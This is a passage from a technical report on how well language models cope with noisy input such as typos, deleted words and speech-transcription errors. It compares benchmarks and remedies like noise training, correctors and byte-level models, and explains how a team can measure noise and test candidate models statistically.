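Larger models kept their lead under typos mostly because they started with higher scores. With 10% typos, the small, medium and large OLMo models lost about 1.7, 2.5 and 1.7 points, or 9.5, 7.9 and 4.3% of their clean scores. The large model lost about as many points as the small one, so its relative drop was smaller only because its clean score was higher. It still scored 36.8 on noisy text, against 16.3 for the small model.

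Instruction tuning raised scores without making the models more robust. The tuned Gemma models' mathematics scores, for example, fell from about 48 to 33 with 40% typos. Gemma and Qwen also improved with up to three solved examples in the prompt, but the gap between clean and noisy scores hardly changed. Either method can therefore raise a team's scores on noisy input, but probably won't reduce the drop from clean input.

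Language had a larger effect, and in one case it changed which family of models was better. The table shows each family's average over all tasks available in each language.

| Language | Gemma, clean → 10% typos | Qwen, clean → 10% typos |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.4 → 57.5 | 62.3 → 58.8 |
| German | 53.0 → 52.2 | 52.9 → 50.8 |
| Russian | 57.3 → 50.5 | 55.0 → 52.4 |
| Hindi | 45.6 → 41.3 | 41.0 → 36.9 |
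| Bengali | 47.3 → 42.3 | 38.3 → 31.6 |

A noise test in English is a poor guide to results in Russian. In Russian, Gemma models average 2.3 points above Qwen models on clean text but 1.9 points below them on text with typos. If both averages fall linearly as typos increase, Qwen overtakes Gemma when about 5% of words have typos, a rate that real writing can easily reach. In English, typos shrink Qwen's lead from 5.9 points to 1.3. These averages cover models of several sizes, so they don't show that any particular Qwen model beats a particular Gemma model.

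Noise generally reduced performance less in languages written in the Latin alphabet than in Hindi and Bengali. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training data and the familiarity of the script. In translation, too, typos in English source text harmed Gemma's output less than typos in other languages did when it translated into English.

### Which kinds of error are worst?

*TokSuite* compares many kinds of error on the same questions. Its 14 models have about a billion parameters each and differ only in their tokenisers. The table shows the average relative drop on English questions.

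| Kind of error | Relative drop |
|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | 4% |
| No capital letters | 7% |
| Missing characters | 13% |
| Spelling errors | 14% |
| Typos such as "doctro" | 15% |
| Characters misread in scanning | 16% |
| Missing spaces | 17% |
| Neighbouring keys | 18% |

Grammatical errors probably did so little damage because they leave most words intact. The English set has only 40 basic questions, so the differences among the last six rows are too small to rank them. The questions are also very short, so one damaged word is a large part of the text. The drops are probably larger than they would be on a random selection, because the researchers chose questions that most of the models got right.

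The drops were much larger for Chinese questions typed in Latin letters, averaging 60% with spaces between the syllables and 53% without them. The Latin spelling, rather than the missing spaces, therefore seems to cause most of the drop.

The model with the smallest drop again did not have the highest noisy score. Under English noise, the version with the TokenMonster tokeniser lost 10% of its clean score, and the Llama 3.2 version lost 15%. But the TokenMonster version had answered 88% of the clean English questions correctly and the Llama version had answered all of them, which implies noisy scores of roughly 79% and 85%.

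### Noisy mathematics problems

In *GSM-Noise*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered school mathematics problems to imitate the messy way real users write. The noise lowered the scores of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, while closed commercial models were more robust. This difference may be due to size or training rather than whether the weights are public. Noise also hurt a closed model, GPT-5.4, in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

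Zhang and colleagues also found that models did better if they first rewrote the problem in a cleaner form. Rewriting can't add missing facts, so at least some of the models' errors must have been on problems that still contained everything needed to solve them.

Even the strongest models fail when a problem becomes ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports tests of 2026 frontier models on school problems with an added sentence meant to be irrelevant. The models handled most of these problems easily, and their errors were largely on those where the added sentence made the question unclear. Extra sentences aren't typos, but the same reasoning applies to a typo that allows two readings.

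Irrelevant material can do more harm in longer tasks. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that adding random documents to the input sharply reduced the accuracy of strong reasoning models. In *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests models that use tools such as search or booking systems, reasoning models were less robust than non-reasoning ones in most scenarios. The reasoning models often invented explanations for the noise rather than filtering it out. A reasoning model therefore won't necessarily cope better with messy input.

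### Missing words in health questions

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, compared misspelt words with missing words. They tested an OpenAI GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an encoder model for medical text. All three models judged the sentiment of tweets and classified medical abstracts by disease. Only the GPT and Llama models also answered questions about patients' notes.

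The researchers added typos, replaced words with others that sound alike, or deleted words, which they call redaction. They made each kind of change at three levels. Patients may leave out words for privacy or forget them. The researchers chose only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so they never deleted words like "the". The table sorts the 72 combinations of model, task, change and level by their effect on the score.

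| Change | Score rose | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5–50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Deletion was the only kind of noise that ever halved a score, and the only one that never raised a score. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers deleted up to 50% of words but replaced at most 30% with sound-alikes. The typo levels are harder to interpret, because the description gives them as a share of characters but also mentions altering 20 to 50% of the letters in chosen words. Still, the result is plausible, because a model can use the remaining letters of a misspelt word but has nothing left of a deleted one.

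A typo can raise the score by hiding a relevant fact, so the cases in which scores rose don't mean that noise helps. One abstract concerned cancer of the gallbladder, and the dataset labelled it a digestive disease. The model labelled it a tumour, which is also true but counted as wrong. When the researchers put typos in the words "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model gave the expected label.

Joshi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain typos. At that rate, by the formula for mixed traffic, a robust model would need to gain about six times as much on the mistyped searches as it loses on the clean ones to match the baseline overall. A strong baseline with a clear lead on clean text is therefore hard to beat, even in a field where errors are common.

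### Disguised and removed information

Noise can obscure information or remove it. A better model may recover "refund" from "refnd". But if a customer writes "I want a" and leaves out the last word, or types the wrong digit in an order number, the information may be gone, and then no model can recover it.

Whether lost information can be recovered depends on whether the rest of the input still points to one answer, and the type of error doesn't settle that. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, deletion turns "quality of life" into "quality of", and most readers could fill the gap. The same question loses "icterus" (a yellowing of the eyes) after "scleral" (of the white of the eye), which is harder to guess, though the patient's notes may contain it. Even a single wrong letter can remove information completely if it produces another plausible word.

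Removed information puts the same ceiling on every model. Suppose 100 transcripts read "I can log in" and contain nothing else of use. In 70 of them the caller said exactly that, and in 30 the recogniser missed the "t" in "can't". The transcripts are identical, so a model that gives each the same answer can be right about 70 at most. In general,

best possible accuracy = sum over all noisy texts of (share of inputs with that text × share of those inputs that have its most common correct answer)

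A model can reach this ceiling but not exceed it without further information, such as the recording or the customer's account.

This limits how much the support team could gain from a noise-robust model. Suppose that, when 10% of words are mistyped, typos destroy the only word that identified the right desk in 3 of every 100 messages. Then no model could recover up to 3 points of model A's 8-point drop. A noise-robust model that scored 86% on clean messages and worked out every recoverable word would still fall to about 83%, 1 point below A.

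Tao and colleagues' tests of embedding models also fit this distinction, since the choice of model mattered much more when characters were wrong than when words were missing.

Models can still differ in how well they guess. Joshi and colleagues also counted accuracy, precision, recall and F1 separately, and 15 of those scores fell by more than half. Twelve were from GPT and none were from BlueBERT. BlueBERT had trained on thousands of examples from the same datasets, while GPT's prompt contained five. Such training can help a model predict the most likely answer when the text is incomplete, but it can't reveal what a particular patient left out.

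### When is the baseline safe?

A strong baseline is safest when the text contains several clues to the answer, errors are light, and its lead on clean text is larger than any drop the noise is likely to cause. Sorting full-length English messages by topic often meets these conditions. Very short requests may not. When Ganesh and colleagues tested small models on them, typos erased a 9-point lead. The table uses the same reasoning for other combinations.

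| Task and noise | Choice |
|---|---|
| Topic of a full-length message, a few typos | Keep the baseline if its lead is clear |
| Any task, candidates from one family in different sizes, about 10% typos | The larger model will usually stay ahead |
| Any task, missing facts or wrong digits | Keep the baseline, since a rival can't restore the facts, and look for the information elsewhere |
| Very short requests, or one word that decides the answer | Test the candidates on noisy text |
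| Mathematics or other reasoning in several steps | Test, even with strong commercial models |
| Languages in which the candidates have little training data or an unfamiliar script | Test in that language |
| Missing words that the context might supply | Test, because models differ in how well they guess |

Numbers need a separate test because typo programs that leave digits unchanged, such as MulTypo, can't show how often a model will act on the wrong price or order number.

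## Can a strong baseline be made robust instead of being replaced?

A strong baseline can often be made robust by training it on noisy text. In the clearest early test, on translation, this recovered about half of what the baseline lost to users' errors and barely lowered its score on clean text. If the support team got the same recovery with model A and lost half a point on clean messages, A would score 91.5% on clean messages and 88% with one word in ten mistyped. Model B scores 86% and 83%, so the team would have no reason to switch.

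There are three ways to keep A. The first is noise training, in which the team trains A on examples such as "I want a refnd", labelled as billing, so that it learns to treat them like the clean versions. This adds no delay at run time, but the team must be able to train the model and know roughly what errors to expect.

A correction step doesn't change A, so it works even with a commercial model that the team can't train. But A receives only the corrected text, so it can't undo a wrong correction.

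If A is a decoder model, the team can also instruct it to write a clean version of the message before answering. The original stays in the prompt, so the model can still use it.

A different kind of remedy is to use a model that reads bytes or characters. Such a model has no word-sized tokens, so a typo can't break a word into strange tokens. This usually means replacing the baseline, although developers can now convert some existing models to work this way.

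### The Charles University experiments

Náplava and colleagues compared noise training with correction in 2021. Their noise program, KaziText, takes its error frequencies from corrected writing in Czech, English, German and Russian. It can drop accents, change capitals, misspell words, replace word beginnings and endings, and alter punctuation, spacing, word order and common phrases. They made a profile of typical errors for each group of writers, such as Czech schoolchildren or learners of English. They estimated the training and test profiles from different texts, so the noise-trained models couldn't simply learn the test's error frequencies.

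The three main tasks were grammatical analysis, finding names, and translation from Czech into English. For each task, the researchers compared a model trained on clean text, a model trained for the same number of steps on a mixture of clean and corrupted text, and the first model with a separate grammar and spelling corrector applied to its input.

The clean model did best on clean text, though its lead in translation was marginal. As the share of edited tokens rose, both alternatives overtook it, and their lead kept growing. The share at which they overtook it varied by task but was never above about 5%. That is about the error rate of the native students' essays described earlier, and far below the rate for learners.

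Correction worked better than noise training for grammatical analysis and name finding, but worse for translation.

A program generated all of these errors, so Náplava and colleagues also tested translation on 2,223 real sentences that Czech users had typed into a translation website. Hand-corrected versions of the same sentences provide the clean comparison. Scores are in BLEU.

| System | Noisy sentences | Corrected by hand | Drop |
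|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 43.3 | 50.9 | 7.6 |
| Noise-trained model | 47.0 | 50.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrector and clean model | 44.1 | 50.4 | 6.3 |

Noise training gained 3.7 points on noisy sentences and lost 0.4 on clean ones. By the formula for mixed traffic, it pays if more than about 10% of sentences are as noisy as these. The corrector gained 0.8 and lost 0.5, so it pays only above about 38%. (Both figures are approximate, because the BLEU score of a mixture isn't exactly the average of the two scores.)

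In the table, the clean model scored 50.9 on the human-corrected sentences, almost 4 points above the noise-trained model's score on the noisy ones. With a perfect corrector, the clean model would therefore have easily outscored the noise-trained model, but the automatic corrector recovered only about a tenth of the loss caused by noise.

### Why each remedy won where it did

Náplava and colleagues had predicted this split. When there is little labelled data, a model can make only a few passes over the examples before it starts to memorise them, which is too few to learn both the task and how to handle errors. A corrector avoids this problem because it has learned about errors from separate data.

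Translation models have far more training data and more capacity, so they can learn both at once. They also avoid the corrector's mistake of changing words that were already right. If a customer called Smyth writes in, a corrector may change the name to Smith, and the translation model never receives the original. A noise-trained model receives the text as typed and can leave an unusual word alone.

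This explanation fits the results, but the three tasks differ in more than the amount of data. Training the translation model on a small part of its data would have tested the explanation more directly. For the support team, a corrector is probably the better choice if it has a few hundred labelled messages, but noise training becomes more attractive with many thousands.

The amount of noise in training also matters. Náplava and colleagues trained their grammatical analyser with increasing amounts of noise for each of four groups of Czech writers. For every group, the best result came from training at about that group's own error rate. This is probably because too little noise gives the model few examples of the errors it will have to handle, while too much trains it on sentences noisier than any it will process. The Coptic translation models described earlier followed the same pattern.

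The researchers also concluded that the amount of noise matters much more than the mix of error types, but there are exceptions. Lowercasing English text cut the name finder's F1 from 91.7 to 49.0, because capitals are a strong sign of a name in English. In German, where every noun is capitalized, F1 fell only from 82.7 to 73.6. Training noise should therefore include any error that removes a clue the task depends on.

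### Does noise training still help current decoder models?

Training on noisy text helps less for general-purpose models. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on about 123,000 instructions, with none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of them damaged. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelt words, in most cases about a quarter of the words in an instruction. The table shows the scores of Qwen 2.5 7B on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

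| Training | Clean prompts | All prompts noisy |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction training | 66.7 | 54.9 |
| Clean instructions | 66.8 | 50.6 |
| A quarter of instructions noisy | 66.7 | 52.4 |
| Half of instructions noisy | 67.0 | 54.8 |

A model trained on noisy instructions scored 4.2 points higher on noisy prompts than one trained on clean instructions, and no worse on clean prompts. But the model without instruction training did just as well, so the noise mostly prevented the damage clean training would have caused. A team that fine-tunes a general model on tidy examples may be making it more fragile without noticing, and mixing in some noise is a simple precaution.

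On the other tests the gains were very small. With every prompt noisy, Qwen's score on MMLU rose from 68.9 with clean training to 69.2 with fully noisy training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain on BBH was 0.3 points. In school mathematics, noise cut Qwen's score from 80.6 to 44.6, and training on noisy instructions raised it only to 45.1. (The printed mathematics scores for partly noisy tests are even lower than for the fully noisy test, which looks like a scoring fault, so only the clean and fully noisy scores are worth comparing.) Many of these errors removed or replaced words, and training cannot restore a number that is missing from the problem.

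Noise training can help much more when the training noise and task both match the team's own, as it did for XLM-R Large on Bangla transcripts. The same training hardly helped that model with typing errors, so a team that expects both kinds of noise has to train on both.

### How often does a corrector break correct text?

A correction step does harm whenever it changes something that was already right. By the formula for mixed traffic, a corrector that breaks a share d of the clean inputs and repairs a share r of the noisy ones pays only when the share of noisy inputs is above

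p* = d / (d + r)

*Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries* (Garg, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for such a calculation. The team, at Amazon, built a small corrector for a music service where people type artists and titles in four scripts. They tested it on 1,618 searches, of which 28.7% were already correct, so a system that changed nothing would have got 28.7% right.

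| Corrector | All searches right | Correct searches left alone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 100% | none |
| SymSpell, a dictionary method | 22.2% | 65.1% | under 1 ms |
| Small model trained on random noise | 25.7% | 74.6% | under 4 ms |
| Small model trained on realistic noise | 41.1% | 88.4% | under 4 ms |
| Claude Haiku, prompted | 48.3% | 53.5% | about 800 ms |

Two of these correctors did worse than no corrector, as did a version of the small model trained on English-keyboard typos, which got only 18.7% right. The version that worked was trained on typos from Japanese phone keyboards, confusions between similar sounds, and real misspellings from search logs. The type of training noise evidently mattered a great deal here, more than Náplava and colleagues' general conclusion suggests.

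Claude Haiku, a small commercial language model, fixed the most searches, but it also changed nearly half of those that needed no change. It tended to replace a short search with a longer guess at what the person meant, such as the full name of the band Mr.Children. When it was wrong, its output was also much further from the right text. A more capable language model, or one with a different prompt, might make fewer unnecessary changes.

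The totals imply that Haiku repaired about 46% of the misspelt searches and the best small model about 22%. By the formula, using Haiku would leave more searches right only if more than half were misspelt, and using the small model only if more than about 35% were. If 14% of searches contain errors, the earlier estimate for health searches, 86% would be right without correction, 79% with the small model and 52% with Haiku.

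Exact match is a strict measure for a search box, since a slightly wrong title may still find the song. Amazon launched the small model in November 2025, and Garg and colleagues report that people in Japan listened for longer as a result. The live system also has a list of checked corrections for popular searches, which protects those searches from the model's mistakes. Still, a team should count the inputs its corrector spoils as well as the ones it repairs, because accuracy on a test set made up mostly of errors will hide the damage.

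### Names, transcripts and dialect

The same problem affects speech transcripts. *Text-only* correctors see the transcript but not the recording, so they can't check what the speaker said. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) concerns the harm they do to transcripts without errors. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) lists other failures of language models given a plain request to correct a transcript. The models added text, repeated words, returned nothing, or tidied the speaker's actual grammar. One model didn't follow the instruction when the transcript was a question, "where is the nist hotel".

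Names are a common reason to use a corrector, but they are also the easiest thing for it to get wrong. *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision* (2025) reports that, in a test on names in classroom recordings, a language model with access to all the course material raised the word error rate from 32.3% to 43.4%. Errors fell when the model received only the relevant material and information about which words sound alike.

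How the corrector applies its changes also matters. *RECOVER* (2026) reports that GPT-4o cut errors in names by up to 48.9% relative to the original error rate. But on very noisy air-traffic recordings, methods that merged several versions of a transcript added so many extra words that the overall word error rate rose from 35.8% to at least 40%. Having the language model select one version instead kept the rate below 35.8%. Selecting is safer because the model can't add words that no version contains.

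Another protection is to correct only the text in which the speech recogniser has low confidence. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) tested this on recordings of people with speech disorders. In one set, corrections improved 63.8% of the low-confidence sentences but only 17.5% of the high-confidence ones. Across three sets, they made 1.1% to 5.0% of the high-confidence sentences worse. Without confidence guidance, the corrector changed a correctly recognised "what" to the more grammatical "what's".

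Given that preference for standard grammar, a corrector may replace a dialect word with the nearest standard one, which is a risk for services whose customers write in dialect. Correcting codes is even riskier because a corrector can only guess at a wrong digit, so it makes sense to exclude codes from correction.

For typed text, a team can have a language model generate several corrections of each message and keep only the changes that most of them share. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) found that this reduced unnecessary changes. However, it requires several generations per message, and even one is slow for a search box.

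### Asking the model to restate the input

The simplest remedy is to prompt the model to restate the message clearly and then answer it, which requires no second model or training. *R³ Prompting* (Tian, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of this, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on reasoning tasks with noisy context by an average of 3.7% over the best rival prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tried the idea on the noisy school mathematics problems of *GSM-Noise*. A prompt alone improved results by 2 to 12%, training the models on examples of the method by 4 to 13%, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, by 3 to 25%. These ranges are wide, so a team can't assume it will get the larger gains. The noise hurt closed commercial models less, and they also had less to gain.

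Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tested a closely related method in which the model repairs the text in a separate call. They added errors to the developer's instruction, as in "Evaluane the sentiment of the given text", but not to the text being classified. The models were Llama 3 8B and the older Flan-T5. One round of repair reduced the relative drop in performance by 42% on average. Up to five rounds reduced it by 44%, or by 59% with a model trained for the job. None of these methods noticeably affected performance when the instruction was clean.

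Repair worked far better on misspellings than on substituted words. With altered letters, the relative drop shrank from 7.7% to 1.6% after one round. With whole words replaced by near-synonyms, it shrank only from 17.4% to 13.0%, because a valid word is a weaker sign of an error. These changes came from a search for the most harmful ones, so ordinary typos would probably do less damage and leave less to recover.

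A developer can repair a fixed instruction once and use it for every message, but each customer's message needs its own restatement. This adds output, and therefore delay, to every message, including the clean ones. A wrong restatement can also cause errors in the rest of the answer. The support team's model may need to output only a label, so restating each message could easily multiply the amount of text it generates.

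### Models that read bytes

Reading bytes helps models handle misspellings. *ByT5* (2021) showed that Google's byte-level model was more robust to artificial character noise than its token-based counterpart, mT5. Later work has tried to measure this advantage with everything else equal, and to make byte-level models fast enough.

*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) reports the most informative comparison. Its byte-level model groups bytes into longer patches to save computation. The table gives the accuracy of three models with about 8 billion parameters on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending for a passage.

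| Model | Training text | Clean | Average of five kinds of noise | 10% of characters missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token model (Llama 3 design) | 1 trillion tokens | 79.1 | 56.9 | 53.8 |
| Byte model | 1 trillion tokens | 80.6 | 64.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 16 trillion tokens | 80.7 | 64.3 | 57.3 |

With the same amount of training text, the byte model scored about 7 points higher on noisy input than the token model. Llama 3.1, also a token model, matched the byte model's average by training on 16 times as much text. Teams rarely choose between two models with identical training, and a widely used token model with much more training may be just as robust. Three of the five kinds of noise were unusual, such as random capitals or text entirely in capitals. With missing characters, which are closer to real typing errors, the byte model led Llama 3.1 by only 0.9 points.

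Results from other byte models support the same conclusion. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) found that models combining bytes and words, with up to 7 billion parameters, matched token models on clean tasks and withstood noise better. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that a byte model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 31.6% on noisy HellaSwag, while a slightly larger Llama model scored 27.7%. Guessing gives 25%, so neither would be much use on such text.

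*TokSuite* isolates the effect of tokenization best, because its models differ only in how they split text. Reading bytes helped with English spelling errors, where the byte-level model lost 4% of its clean score, against an average of 11% for all 14 models. It hardly helped with typos, missing spaces and scanning errors taken together, where the same model lost 14%, against an average of 15%. Making the model bigger didn't help much either. Versions with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22% across all kinds of change.

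Byte-level models are slower because text has at least four times as many bytes as tokens, and the model has to process all of them. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, found that token models generated text 2.8 to 3.6 times as fast as pure byte models. Grouping bytes into words recovered part of the speed but weakened the models' ability to work with individual letters, for instance when inserting a letter into a word.

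A team may be able to avoid training a byte model from scratch. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted the token model Olmo 3 7B into a byte model using less than 1% of a typical training budget. The converted model scored 75.1 on spelling tasks, compared with 56.0 for the original, and did slightly better on programming. Its mathematics score was lower, at 48.9 compared with 55.3, and it lost 1 to 2 points on most other groups of tasks. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the additional training, since the original model also got worse when they trained it further on the same text.

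Bolmo writes about 125 bytes a second when handling one request at a time, compared with 150 for the original model. Fast software for serving many users at once did not yet exist, and all the leading models still used tokens. Spelling tasks also differ from reading misspelt messages. The Llama model that Bao and colleagues converted to bytes had no overall advantage on such messages before noise training.

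### When does repair beat replacement?

A repair only has to recover enough of the baseline's lost accuracy to keep it ahead of the rival. With 20% of words mistyped, model A scores 76%, which is 16 points below its score on clean messages, and model B scores 80%. Recovering just over 4 of those 16 points would put A back in front. If the repair also lowers A's score on clean messages by less than its 6-point lead there, A is better for any mixture of clean and mistyped messages. A baseline with a larger lead on clean text needs less improvement from the repair.

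If the team can train A on noisy data, it can probably do the same with its rival, B, and B may gain more, as the decoders did on Bangla typing errors. The team should therefore compare the two models after training both this way.

Noise training is the first remedy to try if the team has plenty of labelled data, can train the model, and expects errors of a known kind. It adds no delay, and in the Czech translation test it lowered the score on clean text by only 0.4 points. If the team has little labelled data, or uses a commercial model it can't train, a corrector or a restatement is the practical choice. A corrector is worth using only if a high share of messages are noisy or it changes very little that was already right. Restatement suits longer problems where the noisy text still contains all the facts and a second or two of delay doesn't matter.

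Replacing the baseline makes more sense when the noise-robust model is nearly as good on clean text, because the team loses little by switching and has nothing extra to maintain. It is also safer when the errors are too varied to imitate in training and the messages are full of names and codes that a corrector might wrongly change. A byte model is worth considering if misspellings are the main problem and speed isn't critical, but the team should judge it on the same noisy test as the other candidates.

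## How should a team measure its noise and test the candidates?

A team should measure its noise by correcting a sample of its real messages and counting the errors. It should then record the right answer for each message and run every candidate on the original, uncorrected messages, which are the best test available. If there are too few real errors, the team can use simulated ones instead.

### Counting errors in typed messages

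The support team draws messages at random from recent traffic, and someone who knows the products corrects them, changing only what is wrong. The noise level of a message is the number of edited words divided by the total number of words. The team has to decide in advance whether missing capitals, accents and commas count as errors. If a second person corrects part of the sample, any disagreements show where the rules are unclear.

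The team should keep the figure for each message, along with the channel and, if known, the type of customer, because the average alone doesn't always show which model is best.

A few hundred messages are enough for a first estimate. If the noise levels of individual messages have a standard deviation of s, the average over n messages has a standard error of s / √n. With an average of 5%, a standard deviation of 10 points and 400 messages, the standard error is 0.5 points, so the true average probably lies between 4 and 6%. A channel that makes up a tenth of the sample contributes only 40 messages, which leaves its average uncertain by about 3 points either way, so small channels that matter need extra messages.

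The collections of corrected writing that Náplava and colleagues used give an idea of what to expect.

| Writers | Share of tokens with errors |
|---|---|
| English, native students | 4.7% |
| English, learners (three collections) | 6.6–11.7% |
| Czech, native school pupils | 5.8% |
| Czech, web discussions | 15.6% |
| Czech, Romani children and teenagers | 20.3% |
| Czech, learners | 22.1% |
| German, learners | 16.8% |
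| Russian, learners and people who grew up with it abroad | 6.4% |

Native Czech speakers made nearly three times as many errors in web discussions as in school essays, so the setting can matter as much as the writer's command of the language. These rates include errors in grammar, punctuation and word choice, so the rate of typing errors alone is lower. The rates also vary between samples, which probably explains why the rate was 27.1% when Náplava and colleagues tested models on Czech learners' errors. They had estimated that rate from a separate part of the collection.

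### Counting errors in speech transcripts

For calls, the equivalent figure is the word error rate. The voice AI company Hume AI tested about 40 speech recognisers for *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), using its own recordings and audio from online videos. The table gives the range for the ten best systems.

| English speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Native speakers | 4.4–7.0% |
| Second-language speakers, such as Indian or Nigerian | 6.6–13.0% |
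| Conversation between two people | 6.5–8.8% |
| Music in the background | 2.6–4.0% |
| Noise in the background | 12.5–19.5% |

A support line with callers in the street could therefore have several times the error rate of one with callers at home. Public rankings are a less reliable guide. The best known, the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), compared 86 models on 12 datasets in March 2026, and the best models had an average error rate of about 4.4%. But when Hume AI examined 11 of the ranked models, most showed signs of having adapted to the test data. Some transcribed words that the researchers had silenced in the recording.

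The team also has to know which errors the recogniser makes. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues tested eleven live dictation systems in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026). On English spoken in a quiet room, Zoom's system had an error rate of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe 7.3%. On whispered English, Zoom's rate rose to 34.7%, mostly because it left out 28% of the words, while GPT-Live-Transcribe's rose to 8.8%. One person recorded all of these messages, only 16 of them in a whisper, but the gap was similar with 107 other speakers (25.0% against 2.1%). The team should count missing words separately from wrong ones, because no language model can reliably restore missing words.

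Settings can matter more than the choice of recogniser. When Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper behind a filter that discards audio it classes as silence, its error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. The team should therefore measure errors in transcripts from the exact setup it will use. It should also decide whether to count a repeated word or false start as an error when the caller said it. On the quiet recordings, Gemini's error rate was 6.9% against the script the speaker meant to read, but 3.7% against what the speaker said.

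For a reliable error rate, someone should transcribe at least part of the sample from the audio alone. This can take four to ten times as long as the recording, but people who save time by correcting the machine's transcript miss errors. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) covers thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester talking in a quiet room. A version of Whisper got about 10% of the content wrong, and 88.5% of the substituted words changed the meaning. About a quarter of the substitutions changed the meaning but still made sense and sounded like the original, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". The researchers were trained in phonetics but still missed several errors in their first rounds of correction. In a pilot study they cite, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns.

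### Building the test from real messages

The corrected sample contains each message twice, as the customer wrote it and in corrected form. The team labels each message with the desk that should receive it and runs every candidate on both versions. Any drop in accuracy from the corrected version to the original is then due to the errors, not to a difference in topic or vocabulary.

The team should label each message with the desk that finally resolved the case. If someone instead labels the messages by reading them, a message that has lost the word "not" will get the wrong label, and a model that makes the same mistake will count as correct.

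The sample should also stay random. Picking out badly spelt messages makes the test look more demanding, but the score no longer reflects performance on real traffic unless the team weights each noise level by its share of that traffic.

### What simulated errors get wrong

A new service has no messages to test on, and an existing one may have too few noisy ones. In either case, the team can add errors to clean text at the measured rates. However, even errors that real people made can be unrepresentative when a program inserts them in new places.

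Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi collected such errors from the edit histories of Wikipedia pages for *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025). They looked for words that an editor had replaced with a word one character different, and found 9,370 pairs in English and between 3,300 and 15,000 in each of five other languages. They then replaced random words in test sentences with their misspelt versions, changing up to a fifth of the words and no more than four per sentence.

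The one-character rule leaves out many ordinary typos, including swapped letters as in "reufnd", which count as two changes. The collection also has few misspelt names, so Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues had to use a keyboard simulator for their name-finding test. Some pairs may not be typos at all. In one German example, *hören* ("hear") becomes *hörten* ("heard"), an edit that could have corrected the tense. The limit of four words also removes the very bad messages that do the most harm in real traffic.

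The noise level also varied between languages. In the test of logical inference, 14% of English tokens had errors but only 9% of Hindi ones. The encoder model mBERT lost 10.6 points in English and 3.0 in Hindi, but the smaller loss in Hindi may partly reflect the lower noise level rather than greater robustness. A team that simulates errors should measure the noise level of the finished test rather than rely on the program's settings.

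Simulated errors can also make a question impossible to answer. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked for this using MulTypo, the program whose typos English readers mostly found natural. People compared 45 prompts with their corrupted versions and judged that both the meaning and the key information were preserved in 88.3% of prompts at a typo rate of 10%, 76.7% at 40% and 63.3% at 70%. So even at the lowest rate, some of the drop in a model's score may come from questions that no model could answer. The team should read a sample of its corrupted messages and report how many still make sense.

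Liu and colleagues also combined typos with the kinds of grammatical errors that language learners make. The combined loss often differed from the sum of the separate losses. It was about 11 points smaller than the sum for Llama 3 8B on general-knowledge questions, and about 0.15 points larger for DeepSeek-V3.2 on a conversation test scored from 0 to 5. If customers make both kinds of error in the same message, the test messages should also combine them.

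When the model's output is free text, the scoring also needs checking. Liu and colleagues had both a language model and people grade conversation answers. The model's grades were 0.37 points higher than people's for answers to clean prompts and 0.32 points lower for answers to prompts with typos. Each group had only 24 answers, but a bias like that would make every candidate look less robust than it is. The support team doesn't have this problem because a desk label is either right or wrong.

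Even a small set of real messages can help check a simulation. The team can take 300 corrected messages, add simulated errors, and compare how far a candidate's performance drops on them with how far it drops on the customers' original versions. A test of this size will reveal only a large mismatch, but it is still useful if, for example, the simulation doubles an already large drop.

### Comparing two models on the same messages

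Suppose models A and B sort the same 1,000 mistyped messages and get 84% and 83% right, as in the earlier example. The table shows how their answers might overlap.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 780 | 60 |
| A wrong | 50 | 110 |

The 890 messages on which both are right or both are wrong don't help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the other 110. If the models were equally good, each would win about half of these, as in 110 tosses of a coin. With b messages that only A gets right and c that only B gets right, the test calculates

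(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 50)² / 110 = 0.91

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good. At 0.91, A's lead could easily be chance. (With fewer than about 25 disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.)

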